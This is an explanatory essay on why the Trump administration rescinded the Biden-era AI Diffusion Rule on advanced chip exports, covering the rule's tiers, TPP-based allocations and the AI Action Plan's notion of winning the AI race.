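# Why the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and promoted exports of the American AI stack

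## The January 2025 Diffusion Rule and the critical-window argument

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation that required a licence to ship advanced artificial intelligence chips anywhere in the world and capped how many most countries could buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before President Joe Biden left office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan and an executive order to promote exports of complete American AI systems. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

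Biden officials had defended the rule by arguing that very powerful AI might be close and the American lead over China was short, so the United States should hold back chips now even if it lost sales and goodwill. The Trump administration clearly changed the policy, but it is harder to tell whether it also rejected this argument, because a government can drop a rule without disputing the reasoning behind it.

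### Export controls and AI chips

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. In the mission statement below its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says its job is both to run an effective control system and to promote American "strategic technology leadership". These goals conflict whenever a foreign customer wants something that American firms are best at making.

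Export controls still apply to an item after its first sale. A chip's owner may need a licence to send it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to someone else in the same country. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. When BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of approval", an exporter can expect approval unless officials find a reason to refuse; a "presumption of denial" is the reverse. A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying if it meets certain conditions.

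Developers need advanced chips both to train AI models and to run them. A model is a long series of mathematical operations with numerical settings, called weights. A new model produces nonsense, so the developer trains it by feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Training the largest models takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Using a finished model takes far less computing per request, but a company with millions of users still needs large numbers of the same chips.

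BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third) per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. A chip that can do 150 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is exactly the threshold for the most tightly controlled category. A chip that does 300 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score. If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score, and if it has several processing units, BIS adds their scores.

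A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the control if its performance density (TPP divided by the area of its logic silicon in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without this test, a manufacturer could avoid the control by dividing the same silicon into smaller chips. TPP measures theoretical peak performance and leaves out memory speed, which BIS controls separately, but the November 2026 rule still uses it.

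### What the rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022 because it believed even small numbers of advanced chips could help a hostile military. The Diffusion Rule focused instead on clusters of chips large enough to train the most advanced models, and on where in the world anyone could build them. BIS cited reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It concluded that it could police such diversion, the movement of chips from a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one, only by requiring a licence everywhere.

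The rule then sorted the world into three groups, usually called tiers. Buyers in eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could keep buying with few limits if they certified how they would use the chips. The existing near-total denial still applied to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country got an allocation. BIS would presume approval of license applications until the country had used up its allocation, and refuse them after that. A buyer's tier depended on its parent company as well as its location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany still counted as Chinese.

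The default allocation was 790 million TPP per country through 2027. A White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), equated this with up to 50,000 advanced GPUs, the chips most commonly used for AI. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, more than three times the control threshold. A government could double its allocation by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, technology security and clean energy.

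Buyers could obtain chips outside the allocations in several ways. Small orders needed no licence, and neither did shipments to private firms that develop, produce or store the chips, an exception meant to avoid disrupting supply chains. Data centre companies could also apply to become "validated end users" by accepting security conditions and a government review. A universal validated end user, headquartered in the United States or a close ally, could build in most of the world under a single authorisation if it kept most of its computing power inside the allied group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A national validated end user could be based in any country outside the embargoed group and received a separate, larger allocation for each country where it built.

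The rule also imposed the first export controls on model weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its developer and more easily remove its safeguards, and the weights can be quickly copied and sent abroad. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of closed models, meaning those whose weights are kept private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Applications to export them outside the allied group faced a presumption of denial, though American and allied companies could store their own weights in most countries if they met security requirements. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt, and so was any closed model weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. Foreign customers could still use the strongest American models online.

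The rule addressed remote access, the use of chips in a distant data centre over a network, only in limited ways. Buyers in allied countries had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model. BIS also warned American cloud companies that training such a model for a foreign firm's US subsidiary was a red flag.

The regulation took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions for model weights. The public also had until 15 May to comment. According to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies, limit leaks to others* (2025), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the length of the comment period "extraordinary"; it gave the incoming administration time to form its own view.

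### The critical-window argument

No Biden official set out the case for acting in January 2025 as a formal argument. Put together from what they wrote and said, it has four premises:

1. AI capabilities that could decide a military or economic contest may arrive soon.
2. The country that leads when they arrive will gain large or lasting advantages.
3. Access to advanced chips largely determines who leads.
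4. Restrictions on chips work quickly enough to matter at that time.

Therefore the United States should restrict chips now and accept the commercial and diplomatic cost.

The conclusion depends most on the first premise, which is about timing. If decisive capabilities were thirty years away, China would have decades to build its own chip industry, American firms would lose sales throughout that time, and the restrictions might be useless by the time they were needed.

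The preamble to the rule contains a modest version of the timing argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that technical experts across the government expected "the next generation of models", those trained with 10^26 operations, to make it significantly easier to threaten national security, for instance by helping non-experts build chemical or biological weapons. It noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their models "by several multiples each year". The clearest statement about timing concerns the allocations for national validated end users. BIS set these "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need, and scheduled them to grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. A trusted company in Brazil or India could thus reach a given scale of computing about a year after the leading developers.

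BIS intended to use that year to keep the newest models away from hostile states, and to learn what each generation could do and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread. It called this "staged, responsible diffusion". The delay would repeat with every generation for as long as BIS kept renewing the limits. The preamble does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work), a "critical window", or a moment at which anyone wins.

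Officials made the argument more dramatically when talking to journalists. On the eve of the rule's release, a senior White House official told reporters, "We're in a critical window right now", according to Defense One. The official put American models six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and added that "every minute counts". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said at the same time that many leading developers expected AI to surpass human abilities in fields from physics to biology "in the very near future". When asked the next day to name the greatest threat facing the next administration, he cited the "breathtaking speed" of AI rather than China or Russia, the Washington Examiner reported in *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Days later he warned in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine whether China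 or America prevailed. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, later told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* that the administration's work was a foundation for something that would arrive after they had left office.

These statements are good evidence of what senior people believed, but much weaker evidence of the basis for the regulation. Sullivan was reporting forecasts by developers, who have reasons to make bold ones. The rule's justification required only the narrower claim that the next generation of models would be more dangerous than the last.

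The officials went furthest beyond the preamble on the second premise. BIS wrote that national security requires American leadership in AI, but it did not argue that a lead at one particular time would last. Sullivan's wider policy was to stay several generations ahead of China in chips and AI. *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (The Wire China, 2026) called this approach the "Sullivan doctrine". The columnists at Axios shared his sense of the stakes but doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. They wrote that once one country makes a huge advance, others soon match it through research, hacking or spying, much as Russia did with the atomic bomb. If they are right, the value of a one-year lead depends on what the leader can do with it in that year. That could still be a great deal if AI speeds up weapons development or AI research itself, but this claim needs an argument, and BIS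 did not give one in the preamble.

In support of the third premise, BIS cited research showing that, for a fixed model design, more computing power in training is associated with better performance. It also judged that nobody could train a model past 10^26 operations without advanced chips. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* links the administration's first chip controls to a small White House team that took scaling laws seriously early. These laws describe how models improve as developers add computing power and data. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, speaking for the AI developer Anthropic, called hardware "our advantage for the next several years". This adds a second time limit to the argument, since an advantage in chips can also run out. BIS also conceded that better algorithms had let some developers get more from the same computing power,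 so performance did not depend on chips alone.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If every minute counted, four months was a long time to wait for compliance, although BIS counted shipments against the allocations from January, which made it harder to stockpile before the compliance date. The diversion that BIS cited is a reason for a worldwide licence, but it is also a sign that earlier restrictions had been evaded.

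The Biden administration's case for the rule already included a wish to see American technology used abroad, alongside the limits. The White House fact sheet called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Sullivan told Axios that Marc Andreessen, an investor advising Trump's transition team, had made a similar point to him and that he thought it was fair.

### Abandoned, kept or inverted

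An administration abandons the critical-window argument if it denies the timing premise or justifies its policy without reference to timing. It keeps the argument if the four premises still support restriction, whatever the rule is called. It inverts the argument if it still assumes that the American lead is temporary but concludes that the United States should spread its technology quickly before the lead ends.

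The policy alone does not show which of these has happened. A government might block chip sales to China simply because the Chinese army would use the chips, whether today or in twenty years, and that reason does not depend on the critical-window argument. A drive to sell American AI abroad is not enough for an inversion either, because the Biden White House also wanted other countries to build their AI on American technology. An inversion needs a reason why the selling has to happen soon.

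BIS made its case in January 2025 without mentioning AGI or a critical window, so the absence of those terms from a later regulation does not prove that its drafters had abandoned the argument. The evidence may also differ between documents, because strategy papers, executive orders and licensing rules come from different offices and serve different purposes, and the people who write them need not agree about how much time there is.

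## The case against country tiers: innovation and alliances

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations. BIS promised to formally rescind and replace it, but the formal rescission came only in November 2026.

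BIS gave its reasons in a short press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation", "saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements", and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler called the Biden policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said the administration would pursue "a bold, inclusive strategy" with trusted countries while keeping American AI technology away from adversaries. BIS issued guidance on Chinese chips and on diversion the same day.

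BIS revised the release within days, according to a 16 May note in the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The revision seems to have left the reasons unchanged. AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* had already quoted the sentence on innovation, and Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) had already quoted Kessler. Both quotations match the version BIS now posts.

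That version does not address when advanced AI will arrive. BIS closed by promising to keep the United States "at the forefront of AI innovation", but it named no period in which leading would matter most, and it did not dispute the Biden officials' view that the next few years would be decisive. All three claims are about the harm the rule would do, and they could be true whether AGI is two years away or thirty.

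The release was too short to explain how a licensing rule stifles innovation, or why offending a country such as Poland matters. Officials gave a fuller argument in interviews, as did the companies and governments that had lobbied against the rule. They argued roughly that licences delay sales, lost sales leave American firms with less money for research, partners resent being ranked, and frustrated buyers eventually go to Chinese suppliers. Each step is more convincing if the limits were tight, so this section starts with the size of the limits.

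### How many chips the limits allowed

BIS set the limits in TPP, its measure of computing power, and most commentators converted them into Nvidia H100s, at the time the most common chip for training AI models. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* equated the rule's largest company allocation, 5,064 million TPP, with about 320,000 H100s. That gives a score for one chip:

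5,064,000,000 ÷ 320,000 = 15,825 TPP

Officials evidently worked with the same number, because the company allocations in the Bureau of Industry and Security rule are exact multiples of it. The first of them, 633 million TPP, is 40,000 × 15,825. The two limits that matter most for ordinary buyers are then:

Country limit: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 49,900 chips

Small-order exception: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 1,700 chips

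The widely quoted figures of 50,000 and 1,700 are therefore both right. The country limit of 50,000 covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027, while each buyer could use the small-order exception of 1,700 every year.

Newer chips used up the limits faster. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss non-profit CH++ put the country limit at about 16,500 latest-generation chips, which implies roughly 48,000 TPP per chip. The table shows both conversions.

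| Limit in the rule | Million TPP | H100s | Latest chips (CH++ estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 560 |
| Second-tier country, 2025–27 | 790 | 49,900 | 16,500 |
| Same, doubled by agreement | 1,580 | 99,800 | 33,000 |
| One national validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 13,200 |
| Same, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 105,800 |

The limit of about 50,000 advanced chips allowed most second-tier countries a lot of computing power. Poland had about 5,000 advanced GPUs in total, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025). Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 chips. If each counts as one H100, Switzerland could have bought four more machines of that size by the end of 2027 and stayed under the limit. The Carnegie Endowment's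 *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) says most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips, but it predicted that India would reach the limit quickly.

The default country limit looks much smaller when compared with the largest projects. BIS set the company allocations about a year behind the leading developers, and the allocation for early 2026 was 120,000 H100s. It must therefore have thought that the most advanced models of early 2025 needed a cluster of about that size, more than twice the country limit. In June 2025 the House China Select Committee (2025) cited a reported cap of 500,000 advanced chips a year for the United Arab Emirates under one of the new Gulf agreements. Even if those were only H100s, one year's supply would be ten times what the Diffusion Rule allowed by default over three years. Because chips improve so fast, the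 committee wanted such agreements to count computing power instead of chips, as the Diffusion Rule had done.

A country could, however, have held more chips than its limit, because validated companies had their own allocations on top and several could operate in the same place. Three of them could have held 960,000 H100s between them in one second-tier country by 2027, if they had met the security conditions and BIS had approved them.

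### Paperwork and delay

Almost everyone agreed that the rule was burdensome. Warren and Rounds (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, wanted to keep its core but agreed with critics that it was "overly complicated and burdensome", according to The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*. In May, a BIS spokesperson had used similar words and promised "a much simpler rule", according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). In January, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, had called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages.

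The rule's details support the critics. To sell under a country's allocation, an exporter needed a firm purchase order before applying, had to file a separate application for each country, and normally had to ship within a year of approval. A company with universal validated end user status, which was meant for the big cloud companies, had to give BIS 180 days' notice before chips could go to a new data centre.

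Small orders needed no licence, but they still came with conditions and paperwork. The exporter had to sell to the buyer without a distributor, obtain a certificate that the buyer was still under its annual limit, and send it to BIS within 30 days. The exporter also had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, thought the small-order exception "almost meaningless". His *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) made the industry's most detailed case, but it appeared ten days before the rule and described the exception as a cap shared by a whole country, whereas the published rule gave each buyer its own. The Carnegie analysts worried that the exception was too generous. A company could set up shell organisations and have each order 1,700 chips, and thirty of them would be enough to collect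 a country's entire three-year limit in a single year. The analysts proposed cutting the exception to about 300 chips.

Finkle's complaint that the rule controlled technology found in gaming PCs was also overstated. BIS extended an existing licence exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centres could be exported to any country outside the embargoed group.

Glueck's objection to the security conditions was stronger. Validated companies had to meet FedRAMP High, a standard the US government developed for its own most sensitive unclassified data, which requires annual outside audits and strict controls on staff. Glueck wrote that most commercial data centres, even inside the United States, did not meet the standard and had no reason to, and that imposing it would change the economics of building them abroad.

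Waiting for a licence can do more harm than the paperwork. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI centre at the Swiss technical university EPFL, told Swissinfo that his colleagues could not work out how many chips they would need over five years without knowing whether their orders would go through. There was some evidence to support his concern. The United Arab Emirates had needed licences since 2023, and the Biden administration took months to help broker a deal there between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

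But that delay arose under the older case-by-case licensing, and validated status was supposed to reduce it by replacing many reviews with one. The Carnegie analysts warned that negotiating with each country separately would be even slower, because the Commerce and State departments did not have the staff for dozens of deals and thousands of licence decisions. If so, delay is a good argument against requiring licences for a large share of all sales, but a poor argument for replacing tiers with bilateral negotiations. BIS shelved the rule before exporters had to use the new system, so nobody knows how long its reviews would have taken.

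### Lost sales and research

Designing a new chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million of them. Foreign sales therefore help pay for the next design, and a company that loses them has less to spend on staying ahead. This is the most direct way export limits could lead to "stifled innovation", and it matters particularly for Nvidia, which earned more abroad than in the United States (Fortune, 2025). John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected that the rule would make American chipmakers cede markets. Glueck went further, claiming that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent. He offered no calculation, and the published rule seems unlikely to have had that effect, since it left eighteen rich or closely allied buyers almost unrestricted.

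Investors seemed to think the rule would cost Nvidia money. Nvidia's shares had been falling on 7 May, then jumped on the first reports of the repeal and closed more than 3 percent up, according to Axios. One day's share price is weak evidence, since it also reflects whatever else traders learned that day, but it is some of the only evidence about expected sales.

The best reply to the lost-sales argument is that advanced chips were scarce, as Senate Democrats pointed out in a letter about the Gulf deals. They argued that exports would come at the expense of American start-ups. If Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, a limit on sales to India changes who receives the chips but hardly affects Nvidia's revenue. The limits would start to cost Nvidia substantial revenue only once supply caught up with demand. The lost-sales argument therefore applies more to the later 2020s than to 2025,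 and sales figures from the few months before the rescission cannot show whether it is right.

Cloud companies also objected that they need data centres near their customers, partly because some countries require data to stay within their borders and partly because distance slows the service. The United States may also be unable to bring power stations online fast enough for everything its AI companies want to build. BIS acknowledged in January that American developers "may need to build large clusters" abroad, and it left countries with plenty of power, such as Canada and Norway, open to them.

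In the second tier, though, a universal validated company could place no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country and 25 percent in the tier as a whole. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could thus install at most 70,000 in Poland. The Carnegie analysts, who supported tiers, thought the 7 percent limit did little for security and wanted to drop it. Their version of the rule would have kept the tiers and still answered much of this complaint.

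### Resentment in the second tier

BIS was right that the rule put dozens of countries, about 120, in the second tier. This was a downgrade for many of them, including Poland, Switzerland and India, which could previously buy advanced chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had already needed a licence since 2023, so for them the rule mostly changed the terms of an existing restriction.

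The ranking split the European Union, with ten members in the first tier and seventeen in the second, including Austria, Greece, Portugal and every country that had joined since 2004. Members of the European Parliament objected that this undermined the single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Because a buyer's tier depended on its parent company's country, a Polish firm could not escape the second-tier limit by building its data centre in Germany. In their *Joint Statement*, EU commissioners Virkkunen and Šefčovič called the Union "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

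BIS had given two criteria for the first tier. The government had to have measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use AI to advance the interests it shared with the United States. It is not obvious how Poland failed either. The Polish deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the outgoing administration could not give him a specific reason, and called its decision "irresponsible", as Erling reported for Reuters. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked publicly whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow his country's development. Switzerland later hired a Washington lobbying firm to win back full access, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. (The firm was Akin Gump, the same one that tracked the BIS release for its clients.)

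The Polish complaints had little to do with running out of chips. Standerski expected Poland to use less than 10 percent of its limit in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025). He worried that nobody could plan several years of public investment around decisions that Washington might change at will. Small Wars Journal (2025) found the strength of the reaction surprising, given how close the two countries had become on defence since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and concluded that the cause probably lay outside defence policy. The obvious candidates are unpredictability and status. Poland had spent years showing itself to be a model ally, yet it ranked below Ireland on an American list of trusted countries.

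Raising a country's limit does not help if the country objects to having a limit at all. The rule's defenders therefore missed the point when they usually replied that the limits were generous and that Washington would double them for any government that signed a security agreement. The Carnegie analysts noted that the rule gave second-tier countries no way to reach the first tier, and suggested creating one. They also proposed moving the whole EU, Israel and Switzerland to the first tier immediately.

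That proposal shows why the alliance argument is weak as a case against tiers. The argument is a strong objection to the list BIS drew up in January 2025, but the new administration could have answered most of it by drawing up a better list. Some country would always be at the top of the second tier, but it might be one whose goodwill matters less or whose controls on diversion really are worse.

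This claim has the best evidence of the three in the release, because countries learned their tier in January and were annoyed before the rule was enforced. It is less clear how much harm the annoyance did. Poland, Switzerland and the European Commission responded by lobbying. Standerski called the talks with the Trump administration "very constructive" and saw "a big chance" of promotion to the first tier, so the damage was probably still reversible.

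### Buyers turning to China

The last step in the argument is that if American firms cannot supply a country, someone else will, which makes the commercial problem a strategic one. In an earlier post, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), Glueck had written that the framework "guarantees" the United States would cede most advanced AI deployments to China. The law firm Steptoe summarised a more careful version of the argument, that limits on countries aligned with neither side would push them towards China and undermine the American companies that had planned to invest there.

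If American chipmakers lose customers to Huawei, the loss might last, because software written for one kind of chip takes work to move to another. A country that buys Huawei chips because it cannot get Nvidia's may keep buying them after the export limits are gone. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that it was important for AI developers to build on Nvidia's technology, or at least on American technology.

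Huang was talking about China, and the White House disagreed with him there. Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser on AI, said there was still broad concern about what could happen to American chips "once they're physically inside" the country, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*. Krishnan agreed with Huang about the rest of the world. He said the Diffusion Rule had created "GPU haves and GPU have-nots", and that the administration wanted other countries to use American technology at every layer, from chips to models to applications. The administration therefore continued to treat China differently from other countries, but objected to Biden's division of those other countries into tiers.

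But China had little to sell in 2025. Huawei was at least one to two generations behind Nvidia in performance and manufacturing capacity and could not fill the gap in the short term, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. On the day of the rescission, BIS made switching less attractive by warning companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. CSIS was more worried about how second-tier countries would adapt, over the longer run, to the possibility that Washington might cut them off.

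This objection depends on timing, which BIS did not mention in its release. Buyers need years to find another supplier, and China needs years to produce enough good chips for them. The sooner decisive AI arrives, the weaker this objection is and the stronger the critical-window argument is. Nobody can tell from buyers' behavior under the rule whether they would have turned to China, because BIS stopped the rule before any country had reached its limit and had to choose.

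### Trusting the operator instead of the country

BIS had justified the worldwide licence by citing diversion, so the administration also had to address that concern. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, did so at an investment forum in Riyadh on the day of the rescission. He said there had been "a great deal of misunderstanding about the diversion of GPUs" and that diffusion was no risk at all "with a friend like Saudi Arabia", Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters. He said the policy had only ever aimed to keep chips from hostile countries, but the rule had also restricted friendly ones.

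Glueck had supplied the technical argument for this view. Clusters large enough to train a leading model have hundreds of thousands of GPUs and draw so much power that "you can see them from Mars". Chips in an American cloud company's data centre also earn money every day, so the company watches them closely and would notice if they disappeared. This argument is convincing for large sites run by American companies, but it does little to address the reports BIS had cited in January of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in other countries. The Carnegie analysts described Malaysia and Thailand as smuggling hotspots and expected the trade to move elsewhere as soon as Washington cracked down on them.

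Krishnan answered that American companies would run, host and control most of the GPUs in the new Gulf projects. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee in June 2025 that allies could buy chips provided that approved American cloud and data-centre operators ran them, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly to Allow AI Chip Exports to Allies* (2025).

The Diffusion Rule already contained much of what Lutnick described, since its universal validated end users were also approved operators. His approach would keep the approval and remove the country tiers, but it leaves open what to do about the limits on location that went with them. In July 2025, Warren and Rounds asked the administration to preserve the provisions that kept most computing power in the United States, along with strict security for sites abroad.

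The central disagreement is whether a cluster's location matters if an American company runs it. For everyday commercial use, it probably doesn't matter much. But a host government can change its mind, and the Carnegie analysts mentioned the possibility that a foreign state might physically seize an American company's data centre. How bad that would be depends on how powerful the models inside have become, a question BIS left out of its release.

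Some opponents of Biden's tiers still believed that the development of AGI should be controlled or that the American lead over China was narrow. Glueck wrote that everyone agreed the United States must control the development of frontier models "with the potential to create Artificial General Intelligence". He wanted BIS to regulate the few enormous clusters that could produce such a model and leave the rest of the cloud industry alone. After leaving the White House in 2026, Krishnan described the American lead as narrower than many people assume, according to Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, but still concluded that allies should have access to American technology.

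## What the AI Action Plan means by winning the race

In the press release of May 2025, the administration listed its objections to the Diffusion Rule but said little about what the United States was trying to achieve in AI. It gave a fuller account on 23 July in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), 23 pages of recommendations to federal agencies under the title "Winning the Race". Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, who had defended chip sales to Saudi Arabia in May; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser.

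The AI Action Plan never quite says whether winning the race means building a particular machine first or having the most customers. The difference matters for export policy, because a government has a reason to hoard chips in the first case and to sell them in the second.

### From dominance to a race

Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, three days into his term, in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to work out how. In it, Trump treated America as already ahead, a country that had "long been at the forefront" of AI and should now "solidify" its position. The order does not contain the word "race", which Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio added in July when they wrote that it called for America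 to retain dominance "in this global race".

Some of the plan's other language came from Vice President Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, a phrase that also appears in the plan. He said the AI future would "be won by building" power stations and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He also promised to block adversaries from obtaining threatening AI capabilities, and he warned foreign governments against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian countries, giving 5G equipment as an example. The speech thus contained both halves of the plan's foreign policy, selling to friends and denying adversaries. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, which spread over decades without a moment at which one country won.

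The idea of an AI race with China is older than either text. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles soon compared the contest to the space race, and technology companies used the comparison to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio used the race in much the same way in their chapter on cutting red tape. The word "race" alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone in the White House expected the contest to end soon.

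At the launch event, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025).

### Three things to win

The plan's only historical model for winning is the space race, which had an easily recognised goal of putting the first person on the moon. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio described at least three different goals for AI, and switched between them without saying so.

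One meaning of winning the race is reaching a capability before anyone else. The AI Action Plan says America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must remain the leading pioneer of any breakthrough that transforms what AI can do. It also calls for intelligence agencies to collect more information on foreign frontier AI projects. But it does not name a capability that would decide the race, and its only recommendation under the heading about breakthroughs is to fund research.

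Another prize is the largest share of the world's AI users and infrastructure. It has the clearest support in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, because it appears in the only sentence that states what decides the race. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and will also reap broad economic and military benefits. The plan doesn't define an ecosystem or explain how to measure one, though the rest of the document suggests that it includes chips, data centres, models, applications and the people who use them. The plan describes the bottleneck at home as slow adoption by large organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models or tools. The web version makes the point more strongly, adding that it is "the uses of technology" that create growth, jobs and scientific advances.

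The remaining prize is to set standards, which can mean two things. Formal standards are technical rules that governments and companies negotiate in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, where the AI Action Plan complains of Chinese influence over rules for facial recognition. A de facto standard is whatever most people already build on, without a formal agreement. The plan uses the word in this second sense when it says that open-weight models could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

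A country can win one of these prizes and lose another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had experts annotate the plan in *Noteworthy* (2025). One of them, Caleb Withers, wrote that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and usage, although American companies led overall. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues in *AI's Economic Winners* that the countries leading in frontier models will not necessarily gain the most from AI economically.

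The best export policy also depends on which prize the United States is pursuing. Suppose Nvidia has 50,000 advanced chips and can send them either to an American AI developer or to a cloud company in India. If the aim is to reach some capability first, the chips should go to the developer. If the aim is to have the largest ecosystem, the Indian sale may be worth more, since the developer is already a customer and the Indian company might otherwise buy from Huawei. If the aim is to set standards, the choice depends on what software the chips would run. Counting chip sales would overstate the gain for American standards if the Indian company used the chips to run Chinese open models.

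Kratsios later put more emphasis on the ecosystem. He told ministers from Pacific countries in 2025 that the real AI revolution would come from what people did with frontier systems, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). In January 2026 he summarised the plan to a House committee as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. He did not include restricting access to chips. Trump kept using the older and vaguer word "dominance". In December 2025 he wrote in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that American leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains".

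### How the largest ecosystem would set standards

The claim that the largest ecosystem sets global standards is plausible, but it needs several steps:

1. Foreign buyers adopt American chips, cloud services and models when they can get them.
2. Their engineers learn American tools and write software for them.
3. Switching to another supplier then becomes expensive.
4. With so many users in one place, other companies make their products compatible with American ones, and American practice becomes the standard.
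5. The United States keeps the resulting income and influence for a long time.

The plan covers only the beginning and end of this chain. It says that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that sent countries to America's rivals, and that the United States should turn its current lead into "an enduring global alliance". It leaves out developer habits and switching costs, the main factors that would have to turn foreign sales into a lasting alliance.

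The best evidence for the first step comes from mobile networks. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote that Huawei often beat Western companies in 4G and 5G because it bundled equipment, financing, services and support. He thought the plan's export packages showed that the administration had learned from this. His colleague Janet Egan agreed that complete systems would bind countries to American technology more closely than chips alone. She added that American companies, in pursuit of AGI, had underinvested in the practical applications that foreign governments most want, which left an opening for China. If she is right, the companies best placed to reach a capability first may not be good at building the largest ecosystem.

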